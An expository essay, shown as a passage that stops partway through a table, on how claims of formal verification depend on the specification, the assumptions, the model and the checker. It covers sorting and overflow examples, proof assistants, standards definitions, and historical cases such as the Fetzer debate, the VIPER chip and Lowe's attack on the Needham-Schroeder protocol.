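# What "formally verified" means: how verification depends on the specification, in software, mathematics and AI

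## What a claim of verification says

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a system, such as a computer program or a chip design, does what a written specification requires. Testing checks a program only on the inputs tried, while a proof covers every input that the mathematical description of the program allows. Alan Turing saw in 1949 that people could prove properties of programs with mathematical rigour. Such proofs have been a research field since the late 1960s, as the computer scientist Reiner Hähnle recounts in *Program and Code* (2022), and specialised software now does work that people once did by hand. Mathematicians use related software to check theorems, and AI developers use it to check proofs and programs that AI systems write.

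The claim that a compiler or a theorem is "verified" has no definite meaning without the specification it was verified against, much as "Anna is taller" has none until somebody adds than whom. People who report a successful proof usually leave the specification out, which makes "verified" look like a property that the thing has by itself.

### A relation with four places

Written out, the claim is that under the assumptions A, the model M satisfies the specification S, and that the checker C has established this. In symbols, with ⊨ for "satisfies":

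A, M ⊨ S  (by C)

- M, the model, is the mathematical description of the system that the proof is about. Hähnle keeps the word "program" for this mathematical object and "code" for what actually runs on a machine. A proof is always about the program in his sense.
- S, the specification, is a precise written statement of what the system must do.
- A, the assumptions, are what the proof takes for granted about inputs, hardware, users and attackers.
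- C, the checker, is whoever or whatever went through the proof: a mathematician with a pencil, an automatic tool, or a proof assistant (on which more below).

The relation has an exact meaning. Call each way in which the program can execute, from an input to whatever comes out, a run, and let R(M) be the set of runs that the model allows. The specification divides runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so S can stand for the set of acceptable runs, and A for the set of runs in which the assumptions hold. Then A, M ⊨ S means

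R(M) ∩ A ⊆ S

or in words, every run of the model in which the assumptions hold is an acceptable run. (Some security properties compare two runs with each other, for instance to show that a secret has no effect on public output. They need a somewhat larger definition, with the same places to fill.)

The checker, C, does not appear in the formula because whether the inclusion holds does not depend on who checked it. C gives other people a reason to believe that it holds. "X is verified" fills at most one of the four places, and often doesn't fill even that one properly, since X is usually the name of a product rather than a model.

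### A sorting program

Suppose a program should take a list of whole numbers and return it in ascending order, so that (3, 1, 3) becomes (1, 3, 3). An obvious specification is that the output is in order, meaning that no number is larger than any number after it.

A program that discards its input and returns an empty list satisfies a specification that only requires the output to be sorted, because an empty list has no pair of numbers that could be in the wrong order. The proof is correct and takes one line. Logicians call a specification "vacuous" when a system satisfies it for a trivial reason like this.

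A specification for sorting should require the output to be in order and to contain every number exactly as often as the input does, which makes it a rearrangement of the input. For any list of whole numbers, exactly one list meets both requirements, so the specification fixes the output completely. Weaker specifications allow wrong outputs. If the output only has to be in order and as long as the input, a program can return a row of zeros. If it only has to be in order and contain the same numbers as the input, regardless of how often each occurs, a program can turn (3, 1, 3) into (1, 3) and lose an entry. If it only has to be a rearrangement, a program can return its input unchanged.

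| Program | In order | Rearrangement | Both | Both, in at most n² comparisons for n entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | yes | no | no | no |
| Returns zeros, as many as the input has entries | yes | no | no | no |
| Returns the input unchanged | no | yes | no | no |
| Tries every ordering until one is in order | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Merge sort (halves the list, sorts each half, merges them) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

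The specification restricts only the output. The fourth program in the table is correct by this specification but useless in practice. A list of twenty entries has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and at a billion orderings a second the program takes some 77 years in the worst case. Merge sort needs at most 69 comparisons for the same list. Many specifications require only that if the program returns a result, the result is right, so a program that runs forever satisfies them. The specification does not limit memory either. Merge sort in its usual form needs room for a second copy of the list, which a small device may not have, and this problem does not appear in a model with unlimited memory.

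A program may also do things besides returning a list. Hähnle discusses a small Java procedure that prints a number and returns the next larger one. A specification that relates only inputs to outputs doesn't cover the printing. That omission is harmless in his example, but a sorting program could satisfy both requirements above while sending a copy of every list to a stranger.

If the program sorts staff records by surname, the specification no longer fixes the output, because two people named Smith may appear in either order. A payroll system that relies on their original order will sometimes go wrong even though the sorting program meets its specification.

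### Overflow, and three ways to make a claim true

Merge sort commonly finds the middle of a list by adding the first and last positions and halving the sum. With mathematical integers, this always gives a position between the two. Java and many other languages store an ordinary integer in 32 bits, so its largest value is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. On a list of more than about a billion entries, the sum can exceed that limit. It then wraps around to a negative number, and the program looks for an entry at a position that does not exist. A proof that used mathematical integers is still valid, but it applies only to a machine whose integers have no size limit, and no such machine exists.

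Hähnle's procedure is a very small example of this. The natural specification is that the output equals the input plus one. This is true for every input with mathematical integers, but with Java's integers it is false for one input, 2,147,483,647, for which the procedure returns −2,147,483,648.

To get a true claim, one can keep the idealised integers in M, write the exception into S so that the specification demands the wrapped-around value in that one case, or add to A the assumption that the input is below the maximum. One may call the procedure "verified" in all three cases, but the claims differ considerably in their value to users. With the idealised model, users get no warning of the exception. The exception in S is accurate, but few people want the behaviour it permits. The extra assumption makes callers responsible for keeping the input below the maximum, which is fine if they know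 about it.

According to Hähnle, most verification tools offer the idealised integers as an option even though they are incorrect in general. He argues that exact wrap-around behaviour is surprisingly hard to specify and harder to prove things about (2³⁰ times 2, for example, must equal −2³¹), and that procedures like these are meant for inputs on which the two kinds of integer agree. This defence seems reasonable as long as somebody makes sure that the inputs stay in that range. The range is then an assumption and should be written down in A.

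### Stronger and weaker claims

One specification S₁ implies another, S₂, when every run that S₁ accepts is also one that S₂ accepts, that is, when S₁ ⊆ S₂. A proof of the first then gives the second for free:

R(M) ∩ A ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₂

A proof that a program returns its input rearranged in order also proves that it returns an ordered list. The reverse does not follow, because a program that always returns the empty list returns an ordered list but not a rearrangement of every input. The strength of the claim that a program is "verified" therefore depends on the specification. The weakest specification accepts every run, so every program satisfies it, while the strongest accepts no run, so no program that runs can satisfy it.

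Specifications cannot always be ranked by strength. "In order" and "a rearrangement" are both weaker than their combination, but neither implies the other. If one program has a proof of the first and another has a proof of the second, we cannot rank them by which is "more verified".

Unlike a stronger specification, stronger assumptions make a claim weaker. If a proof assumes that the input list is already sorted, a program that does nothing satisfies the full sorting specification. If the assumptions contradict each other, no run meets them, so R(M) ∩ A is empty and every program satisfies every specification. One claim is sure to be at least as strong as another about the same model only if its specification implies the other's and it makes no assumption that the other doesn't.

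### Proof assistants and kernels

Most of the machine-checked results that people now argue over come from proof assistants, which are programs in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a language exact enough for a machine to check every step. Lean is both a proof assistant and a programming language, and its users maintain Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Writing proofs in this much detail is tedious, so proof assistants include automation that searches for steps, and AI systems can supply whole proofs.

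Whatever produces the proof doesn't have to be reliable, because a small component called the kernel checks each inference against the rules of the logic and rejects the proof if any inference fails. A fault in the search wastes time, but a fault in the kernel could let a false theorem through, so developers keep kernels small, and some have written independent kernels that can check the same proofs on different machines. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the proof to count but is not itself proved. Checking proofs this way reduces it to the kernel, the software and hardware the kernel runs on, the axioms, and the code that translates what the user typed into what the kernel receives.

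Many other verification tools return only a "yes", with no proof that a separate program could check. The whole tool is then in the trusted base, and a logic error in it may make it return the wrong answer. Such tools can still be useful, since a bug they find is a bug even if the tool itself is flawed. But a "yes" from them needs other support, such as a long record of agreement with tests.

A kernel checks whether a proof establishes the statement as written, so it accepts both the one-line proof about the empty list and the long one about merge sort.

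### Where error can enter

Every verification result involves five things: the system itself, a model of it, the property people have in mind, a formal version of that property, and a proof. The proof shows that the model satisfies the formal property. No such proof shows that the model matches the system or that the formal property captures what people had in mind. If either doesn't hold, the outcome can be bad even though the proof is correct.

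A formal model can omit details of the system it describes. Programs in the language C can write to memory outside their own variables, and attackers often exploit this. If a model of C excludes such errors, an analysis based on it can be sound in every step and still miss them all. A subtler gap arises because C leaves open the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. A tool may assume one order while the compiler that builds the real code picks another, and the mismatch can go unnoticed for years. No proof can establish that a model matches the actual machine, because the machine is not a mathematical object. Engineers reduce mismatches by testing the model itself. They make it executable, run the same programs on it and on real hardware, and compare the results.

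Turning a short informal requirement into a formal specification involves decisions that the original phrase leaves open. Anyone specifying "memory safety" has to decide whether it covers concurrent threads, interrupts, and devices that write to memory directly. A meaningful formal version of "the drone never enters a no-fly zone" needs a model of the air, the engines, the sensors and the onboard computers.

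Verification catches faults in the system itself. If the program has a run that violates S, there is no correct proof of A, M ⊨ S unless the model omits that run or the assumptions exclude it.

### What is objective and what people choose

Once someone has fixed M, S, A and C, whether M satisfies S is an objective matter. People who check the same proof must reach the same result, whatever their other views. The answer exists but may be hard to find, because no algorithm can settle the question for every program and every specification, and a failed search for a proof establishes nothing by itself. The choice of S and A, however, is a human decision, which people can make well or badly.

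Hähnle reaches nearly the same position from a dispute about whether verification is possible. The philosopher James Fetzer had argued in 1988 that no proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do. Hähnle agrees about code but not about programs. He thinks proofs about programs are neither subjective nor a social construct, but that the choice of what to prove depends on the purpose, which may have economic, social or political motives. He emphasises the choice of model, whereas the statement above emphasises S and A, but the overflow example shows how easily a limitation can be moved between the model, S and A. He also thinks that some vendors profit from the confusion between code and programs. They suggest that the code on a customer's machine is secure when someone has analysed only some aspects of some of the programs. His example is Apple's slogan "Security. Built right in."

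People choose the specification, but the choice is not arbitrary, because a specification can fail to capture what they want. For example, someone who wants a program to sort lists might accept "the output is in order" as the specification. A colleague could point out that this is a mistake, because a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification without doing what they wanted.

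### Verification and validation

Engineers have long had separate words for these two kinds of check. ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management, defined verification in its 2005 edition as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". Electropedia's *verification* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary that has since been marked obsolete, reproduces this wording. A note adds that the corresponding status is called "verified", a word that leaves out the definition's reference to requirements. Electropedia's *validation* (2024) takes its definition of validation from the 2015 edition of ISO 9000. That definition has the same form, except that the requirements are those "for a specific intended use or application". In May 2026, ISO's *Quality management* (2026) replaced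 the 2015 edition and modified some definitions, so both wordings come from earlier editions.

The other standard people cite is IEEE 1012, from the engineers' association IEEE. In its 2004 edition, as quoted in *Verification (glossary)* from SEBoK, a systems engineering reference work, verification concerns whether the products of a development phase "satisfy the conditions imposed at the start of that phase". In the companion entry, SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)*, validation includes evidence that the products "solve the right problem" and meet users' needs. The current edition, IEEE (2025), still pairs conformity to requirements with intended use and user needs. Under the phase-by-phase definition, a project can pass verification at every stage and still deliver the wrong thing if the requirements were wrong at the start. Neither ISO nor IEEE restricts verification to proof. Tests, reviews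 and inspections also count, which is why the word "formal" in "formal verification" matters.

The best-known version of the distinction is a pair of questions that the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* attributes to the software engineer Barry Boehm, writing in 1984. For verification, the question is "am I building the product right?", and for validation, it is "am I building the right product?" These questions distinguish the two better than Boehm's longer definitions do. UC Irvine's lecture slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010) give his definition of validation as a check at the end of development that the software complies with its requirements. If those are the written requirements, the check is still verification in the sense used here.

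The same slides include an example of a flawed specification, apparently by accident. One sample requirement is that the doors of a train shall open when the train is stopped, and the criterion for success is that they open once ground speed equals zero. A door controller that does this passes verification, but it also opens the doors when the train halts at a red signal in a tunnel. Another criterion has the doors lock once the train reaches one mile an hour, which leaves their behavior between zero and one mile an hour unspecified. A proof that the controller meets both criteria would be correct, but it would not help anyone notice the tunnel problem, which requires thinking about how trains operate.

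A table in SEBoK's *System Validation* describes verification as "based on truth" and validation as "based on value judgement". That is roughly right, but validation also depends on facts. Validating this controller involves a value judgement, on which almost everyone agrees, about whether passengers should be able to step out into a tunnel, but it also involves finding out whether the controller would let them.

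### "Verified" in work on AI

People who work on AI use "verified" in at least three senses. In the strict sense, a checker such as Lean's kernel has accepted a proof, and everything above applies. Far more often, the word means that a program passed a set of tests, or that an answer matched one on file. These are the senses behind "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", a training method that rewards a model when its output passes an automatic check.

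Passing tests also fits the relation, but A must then include the very large assumption that the input will be one of those tested. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ lists of ten 32-bit integers, and a generous test suite for a sorting program might contain a few thousand of them. Tests have one advantage over proofs in that they run the code itself on a real machine, so they depend much less on a model.

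In the remaining sense, "verified" means that people have reviewed something and judged it sound. The word has this sense in the name of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks for AI systems, where it means that human developers screened the tasks. A program that an AI system writes for one of them counts as a solution if it passes the task's tests, and no proof is involved.

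## Early disputes over what had been proved: programs, a chip and a protocol

Computer scientists were arguing about what a proof about a program establishes long before AI systems wrote such proofs. They argued in print from 1979 into the early 1990s, first about programs in general and then about a microprocessor whose makers' claim of proof led to a lawsuit. A third case, a security protocol that researchers analysed in 1989 and broke in 1995, drew less controversy, but it is simple enough that one can change the assumptions and the specification separately and see how each affects the result.

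### Proof as a social process

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, asked how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. In their view, reading a proof is only the beginning, because published proofs are often wrong. Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. In a more recent case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object, exchanged proofs, and could find no error in either. A third group then produced another proof that agreed with the American result, and the Japanese group reconsidered. They argued that a theorem becomes credible when people restate it in their own terms, generalise it and apply it elsewhere without finding a problem.

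Proofs about programs get no such treatment because they are long and dull, each concerns only one program, and hardly anyone wants to read them. De Millo and colleagues concluded that people could only reject these proofs or accept them "as a pure act of faith", so verification could not do for software what proof does for mathematics.

Reactions to the paper were mixed. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), quotes a critic who did not think that a general election should decide whether a theorem is correct. Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of mathematical programming, called the paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". But he conceded that long formal proofs are unconvincing, and he defended short proofs that people write and understand. A developer of statistical software sided with the paper in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He could not recall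 a case in ten years of work where a proof of correctness would have been useful. He divided software errors into implementation bugs and specification errors, and a proof of correctness addresses only the first kind.

The 1979 argument is about the checker, C, and why anybody else should trust it. Proof assistants with small kernels have since weakened it considerably, because a reader who trusts the kernel needn't read the proof. That reader still has to read the specification, though. The paper's abstract lists the complexity of specifying real programs among the reasons verification is hard to justify. A specification is usually much shorter than the proof, so the reading, restating and reusing that the paper describes could work for specifications if people take the trouble.

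### Fetzer's argument

In September 1988 the journal that had carried the 1979 paper, *Communications of the ACM*, published *Program verification* by James Fetzer, the philosopher whom Hähnle discusses. Fetzer agreed that verification could not deliver what its advocates promised, but he rejected the sociological explanation. Three critics, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, condensed his case into three claims, which the logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), sets out roughly as follows:

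1. Program verification is meant to provide a mathematical method for guaranteeing how a program will perform.
2. Such a guarantee is possible for algorithms, which no machine can execute, but impossible for programs, which machines can execute.
3. Trying to guarantee reliability where no guarantee is to be had gains little and may do great harm.

Fetzer called this summary perfectly reasonable, as long as the first claim described the position of verification's supporters.

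Fetzer's case depends mostly on the second claim. He argued that an algorithm is an abstract procedure, such as the rules of merge sort, and that people can prove things about it with the certainty they have in geometry. A program in his sense (roughly what Hähnle calls code) is part of the physical world, since it causes a machine to do things. We know how physical things behave only from experience, which never gives the certainty of a proof. Any proof about a running program therefore needs premises about the machine, for instance that the chip adds correctly and that the compiler translates correctly, and nobody can prove those premises by logic. Fetzer called a proof about abstract objects conclusive and absolute, and one about physical objects at best inconclusive and "relative".

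By "relative", Fetzer meant relative to premises about the machine, which belong in M and A, not relative to the specification. If engineers could build a machine that never departed from its mathematical description, his objection would not apply to it. But a program that returns an empty list would still satisfy the specification "the output is in order" on that machine, and it would be useless for sorting.

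### The replies

The University at Buffalo's bibliography *Can Programs Be Verified?* lists fourteen letters that *Communications of the ACM* published about Fetzer's article in 1989 alone. In one of them, *Editorial Process Verification*, Mark Ardis and nine other researchers protested that Fetzer had misstated the aim of their field, which had never been to give an absolute guarantee.

They were partly right. Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field, had allowed for hardware faults when he wrote that once the program, the compiler and the hardware had been proved correct, one could predict results with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". But other statements were bolder. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to the critics, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1989) described the goal as eliminating the testing of programs on cases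 and having the user debug a machine-checkable proof instead.

A shortened quotation in the debate shows how easily premises about the machine get lost. Barwise quoted Hoare as saying that programming is an exact science because one can in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. The mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that Barwise had dropped four words from Hoare's sentence, "in any given environment", without marking the omission. Barwise replied that an earlier draft had contained an ellipsis, and that restoring the words would not settle the matter because "environment" can mean either a program's physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Fetzer is right that no proof is possible in the first sense, but one is possible in the second, and its usefulness depends on how accurate the description is.

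He took the same view of the whole controversy. He called treating a mathematical model as identical to the thing it models the "Fallacy of Identification", and he found this fallacy among verification's supporters. Theorems about programs are theorems about models, and people apply them to machines as they apply geometry to fields. Engineers and physicists do this all the time, with justified confidence but without absolute certainty, and models of computers are better than most because people designed the machines. Fetzer's third claim therefore doesn't follow from his second, because a proof that can't guarantee what a machine does may still be useful.

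Bevier, Smith and Young had said something similar about hardware. They admitted that a physical logic gate doesn't always behave like the Boolean function that describes it, but argued that the gap is small enough to ignore, and that anyone who denied a useful relation between the two would have to deny that physics is possible. Lawrence Paulson had also written one of the fourteen letters, with Cohn and Gordon, his colleagues at Cambridge. Decades later, his *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* again compared program proofs with physics. Newton's propositions are theorems about a model of the planets, and they are accurate enough to land people on the moon. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against somebody who claims that verification lets us abandon testing. McCarthy's statement of the goal comes fairly close to that claim, so at least one person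 held something like the position Fetzer attacked.

McCarthy and Barwise addressed the specification, which the arguments so far do not. McCarthy listed five reasons to doubt a program despite a proof: the machine may break down, the manual may describe the machine wrongly, the compiler may be faulty, the program that checks the proof may be faulty, and the formal specification may not describe what the person who ordered the program wanted. Fetzer's argument covers the first three and arguably the fourth, since a proof checker also runs on a machine, but it does not cover the fifth.

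McCarthy then proposed writing two specifications for any program that deals with the outside world, and illustrated them with a program that controls landings at an airport. It receives requests to land, detects whether the runway is clear, and tells pilots when to land or slow down. The first specification, which he called illocutionary, relates these inputs to the outputs. For example, the program must not clear an aircraft to land until the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program satisfies this specification is a purely mathematical question. The second, which he called perlocutionary, is that the aircraft land safely. (McCarthy took the terms from the philosophy of language, where they distinguish commanding someone to do something from getting them to do it.) To prove that the program satisfies the second specification, one must assume that the sensors work, that pilots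 obey, and that every aircraft that turns up is using the system. McCarthy thought that discussions which ignore the difference between the two specifications are "doomed to confusion".

Barwise made nearly the same distinction. He wrote that proving that a program carries out an algorithm is of little use if the system needed a different algorithm. Proving a whole computer system correct would also require a model of its surroundings and its users, including what a user believes about the program and whether she can use a mouse. He thought modelling the computer was easy by comparison. He attributed many bugs in released software to situations the designers had failed to anticipate, rather than to errors in the program.

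Testing can help check the specification as well as the machine. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, who works on the operating system kernel seL4, what his team still tests in code they have fully verified. Klein's answer included speed, the proof's assumptions, and whether the kernel's interface is what people intended, which is a test of the specification.

### A specification that every program meets

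The computer scientist Peter Ladkin replied to Fetzer in *Fetzer* (2019), a message to a mailing list on system safety. He points out that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. Every program meets a specification that is logically equivalent to TRUE, such as "the aircraft lands safely or it does not", and proving this takes one step of elementary logic. Some verification is therefore possible, so Fetzer's claim that it is impossible is false.

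This is the weakest possible specification, because it accepts every run. Ladkin means the argument to cover real programs on real hardware, and it does, because the specification holds even if the computer miscalculates, loses power or catches fire. The proof needs no premise about chips or compilers, so it isn't relative in Fetzer's sense.

This is a valid counterexample to the claim that no proof can ever establish anything about a program on a physical machine. Fetzer comes close to that claim in his abstract, where he says that programs, unlike algorithms, are not appropriate subjects for deductive verification. The counterexample has less force against the abstract's last sentence, where he denies that verification could be a "generally applicable and completely reliable method for guaranteeing program performance", because a proof that the aircraft will either land safely or fail to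 do so does not guarantee performance.

Suppose instead that S rules out something the machine could physically do, such as clearing two aircraft for the same runway at once. Logic alone does not prevent the machine from doing this, so a proof that it won't must use a premise about how the machine works, and that premise rests on experience. Fetzer's point therefore holds for every specification that rules out some physically possible behaviour, which includes every specification of practical use.

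Ladkin says that Fetzer's argument fails because it leaves specifications out completely. That diagnosis is more useful than the counterexample. Whether programs can be verified depends on the specification. The answer is yes for TRUE, with complete certainty, while for other specifications it depends on the program and on what one assumes about the machine. Ladkin also notes that a proof isn't enough to make a system dependable, since somebody must check that the specification is correct. His own example shows why, because a landing program that crashes every aircraft has a flawless proof that it satisfies TRUE. By his account, software engineers never accepted the refutation, and it was never published.

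### VIPER: four descriptions of one chip

While the letters were appearing, a British company was selling a microprocessor with a proof as its main selling point. John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott had designed the chip, VIPER, at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a UK Ministry of Defence laboratory, for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power stations. The name stands for "verifiable integrated processor for enhanced reliability". They kept the chip simple, with few instructions and no ordinary interrupts, and designed it to stop whenever it detected an error in its own state. In 1986, according to MacKenzie, a Cabinet Office advisory council had suggested that mathematical proof should eventually be mandatory for any system whose failure could kill more than ten people.

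A direct proof that thousands of logic gates do what a processor should do was out of reach in the 1980s, so the designers described VIPER at four levels and planned to connect each with the next:

- Level A, the top-level specification, gives the effect of each instruction on the memory and the visible registers.
- Level B, the major-state machine, breaks each instruction into a sequence of steps.
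- Level C, the block model, is a diagram of the main components with a description of what each one does.
- Level D describes the logic gates in enough detail to control the equipment that makes the masks for manufacturing the chip.

Each level is the specification for the level below it and a model that must satisfy the level above. "VIPER is verified" could therefore refer to several claims, and the evidence for them varied a great deal.

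| Link | Evidence by 1989 | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' intentions to A | None that logic can check | impossible |
| A to B | Cullyer's proof on paper, then Cohn's in a proof assistant | complete |
| A to C | Cohn had derived how C behaves but had not finished comparing it with A | partial |
| C to D | Simulation and case-by-case checks | none |
| D to the chip | Independent manufacture by two firms | impossible |

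RSRE had hired the University of Cambridge to check the upper levels by machine, and Avra Cohn did the work. Cullyer's paper proof for levels A and B had taken him three weeks. Cohn's version in the proof assistant HOL took six person-months to set up and ran to more than a million inferences. She reported the result in *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* (1987). The subtitle, "The First Level", limits the claim, and anyone who cites the paper without it makes a much larger one. Cohn then worked on the block model and produced a partial proof of over seven million inferences before concluding in May 1988 that finishing it would take too much further work.

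### What the proofs left out

Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), explained how little one could infer from her own results. The proof linking descriptions A and B was complete, but it covered only the flow of control. Both descriptions represent the arithmetic-logic unit, which does the processor's calculations, by the same formal expression, so the proof did not depend on what that expression computes. It would still have succeeded if both descriptions had made the unit add numbers wrongly. VIPER was verified "at the major state level", and Cohn insisted that people include such a phrase whenever they called the chip verified.

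Other gaps came from the specification. An operator can reset VIPER from outside, and the chip times out if the memory fails to respond, but level A includes neither feature, so no proof against it could show that they work. To derive the behaviour of the block model, Cohn had to assume that nobody resets the machine during an instruction and that the time-out never triggers. Those assumptions are sensible for a proof about ordinary instructions, but they mean that a block design could have a complete proof and still reset incorrectly, and that the fault could end up in the chip.

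The formal descriptions could also be wrong. Cohn's work revealed minor errors in both the top-level specification and the major-state model. The manufactured chips did not have these errors, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. This suggests that the proofs and the chips were only loosely connected, which weakens the claim that the chips were verified. Cohn also swapped the names of two lines when she translated the block diagram into logic. She then derived plausible-looking results from the faulty description and noticed the error only later, by chance.

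Cohn concluded that "proof" does not meaningfully apply to a physical chip or to its designers' intentions. Fetzer's argument makes the same point about the machine but leaves out the intentions. Her conclusion was far milder than his, as she wanted more verification and more exact descriptions of it, including which features the specification omits, how detailed the model is, and what the proof assumes. She also addressed a question raised by De Millo and colleagues about why outsiders should believe a proof with millions of steps. She suggested a standard format, an idea she credits to Keith Hanna, in which one site could send a proof to another to check by machine.

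### The marketing and the lawsuit

Sales material described the proof less carefully. Cohn quotes a claim that VIPER came with "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". The claim appeared in a brochure from Charter Technologies, a small English firm that sold VIPER tools under licence, and on the registration form for a VIPER symposium at RSRE. She was willing to attribute it to loose wording. But she wrote that another firm's claim of a proof for the gate-level design could be called false, because to her knowledge nobody had completed a formal proof at or near that level. According to MacKenzie, the technical press claimed that VIPER had been mathematically proved free of design faults.

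NASA commissioned an outside assessment from Computational Logic, a Texan firm that was developing its own verified processor. In *Report on the formal specification and partial verification of the VIPER microprocessor* (1990), Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt accepted only Cohn's proof linking levels A and B as formal. For levels C and D, the RSRE team had relied on what they called "intelligent exhaustion", which combined simulation with case-by-case checking. Brock and Hunt objected that nobody had proved that the cases were complete or that the translation into the simulator's language was correct. They concluded that the chip had been "intensively simulated and informally checked" but not formally verified. Cullyer saw a draft in 1989 and repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margin.

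VIPER was selling badly by then, only partly because of the dispute over proof. It was also slow, and customers preferred processors whose bugs they already knew. One defence project had adopted it, and its only civil use was in signals at Australian railway crossings. Charter asked for compensation, complained to members of parliament and the press, and in January 1991 sued the Ministry of Defence in the High Court, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested this, but Charter went into liquidation before the case could be heard, so no judge ruled on it. In the *Nature* article *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) calls VIPER the first commercially available microprocessor whose design is "claimed to have been proven correct".

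Nobody had found a bug in the chips. The court would have had to decide whether the reasoning connecting the design to its specification amounted to a proof. Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, later defended the broader use of the word "proof". He argued that if only fully formal derivations count, most of mathematics is unproved, and said the ordinary standards of mathematicians and engineers were good enough for him. That defence has some merit for a careful argument on paper, but less for simulation when nobody has shown that the cases are complete. In April 1991 the ministry issued a standard for safety-critical software, in which it distinguished "Formal Proof" from "Rigorous Argument" and stated that the second was no substitute for the first.

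The lawsuit was thus mainly about C and M, the kind of checking done and the description of the chip that was checked. There would have been little to argue about if the claim had filled in all four places. "The major-state machine satisfies the top-level specification, as checked in HOL" would have been poor advertising, but it is true, and Brock and Hunt accepted it.

### The Needham-Schroeder protocol

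The third case concerns security, where writing the specification is especially hard because it has to anticipate an opponent. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two computers on a network convince each other of their identities, even if an intruder can read, block, alter and forge messages. It relies on public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message for Bob with his public key, but only Bob can decrypt it. The full protocol includes messages for fetching these keys from a server. If Alice and Bob already have each other's keys, three messages remain, where N₁ and N₂ are fresh random numbers that Alice and Bob respectively have just chosen:

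1. Alice to Bob, encrypted for Bob: N₁, Alice
2. Bob to Alice, encrypted for Alice: N₁, N₂
3. Alice to Bob, encrypted for Bob: N₂

Only Bob can read the first message, so when N₁ comes back, Alice concludes that Bob has answered. Only Alice can read the second, so when N₂ comes back, Bob concludes that he is dealing with Alice. Alice and Bob then treat the two numbers as secrets that they can use to authenticate later messages.

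Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham himself analysed the protocol in *A Logic of Authentication* (1989). Their logic, known as BAN from their initials, has formulas for what each participant believes and rules for how messages change those beliefs. Under one rule, if Bob believes that Alice once said something and that it is fresh, he may conclude that she believes it now. Before applying the rules, the analyst rewrites each message in an idealised form that states what the sender means by it. Burrows, Abadi and Needham derived that, by the end of this protocol, each side believes that the other regards the random numbers as secrets the two share. They also noticed that an intruder could replay the key server's messages to pass off old keys as current.

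The three stated a restriction on their analysis. They allowed for hostile intruders on the network, but their logic dealt with the beliefs of trustworthy participants and did not attempt to cover dishonest ones.

### Lowe's attack

In 1995, seventeen years after the protocol appeared, Gavin Lowe published an attack on it. The attack requires a dishonest participant, here called Mallory, who has his own legitimate key and with whom Alice chooses to communicate. Mallory runs two sessions at once, one with Alice under his own name and one with Bob in which he pretends to be Alice.

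1. Alice starts a session with Mallory and sends him N₁ and her name, encrypted for him.
2. Mallory decrypts this, encrypts the same contents for Bob, and sends them on. Bob sees what looks like Alice starting a session with him.
3. Bob replies with N₁ and N₂, encrypted for Alice. Mallory intercepts the reply but can't read it.
4. Mallory passes it to Alice unchanged. She is waiting for an answer from Mallory that contains N₁, and this one does.
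5. Alice completes her session by sending N₂ back to Mallory, encrypted for him. Mallory now knows N₂.
6. Mallory encrypts N₂ for Bob and sends it. Bob concludes that he has completed a session with Alice.

Alice has done nothing wrong and doesn't know that Bob is involved. If Bob is a bank that treats N₁ and N₂ as proof of identity, Mallory can now order payments from Alice's account. Mallory didn't have to break any encryption, because he got Alice to decrypt Bob's message for him.

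The repair adds Bob's name to the second message. At step 4 Alice would then find the name Bob where she expected Mallory, and stop. In a 1996 paper, Lowe modelled the original and repaired protocols in FDR, a program that searches all the states of a finite model. He checked whether Bob completes a session apparently with Alice only if Alice has been running one with Bob. For a small system with one initiator, one responder and an intruder, FDR found the attack on the original protocol and no attack on the repaired version. Lowe then proved by hand that if the small system is secure, so are larger ones.

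### Changing one thing at a time

BAN endorsed the protocol in 1989 and Lowe broke it in 1995, though its three messages had not changed since 1978. This comparison doesn't quite show that the verdict depends on the specification, because the two analyses differed in more than one way. Lowe changed A by allowing dishonest participants. He also changed S by checking a property of the sessions themselves, where BAN had derived the participants' beliefs.

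The model differed too. In BAN's idealised version of the third message, Alice tells Bob that N₁ is a secret between the two of them. The real message contains only N₂, not N₁ or Bob's name. If Alice is talking to Bob, the idealised version fairly represents what she means. In Lowe's attack she intends the message for Mallory, so the idealised version attributes to her a claim about Bob that she isn't making. The BAN derivation also assumes that Alice regards N₁ as a secret shared with Bob, which is false in the attack. So the derivation may be correct in every step and still not apply to the run that Lowe found.

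A cleaner test keeps the messages fixed and varies the assumption and the property separately. Both columns of the table below assume that Alice and Bob are honest, the encryption is unbreakable, nobody can mistake a random number for a name, and outsiders without keys can interfere with messages.

| Property | Everyone with a key is honest | Some people with keys are dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| If Alice completes a session with Bob, Bob was answering Alice | holds | holds |
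| If Bob completes a session with Alice, she was recently running the protocol with somebody | holds | holds |
| If Bob completes a session with Alice, she was running it with Bob | holds | fails |

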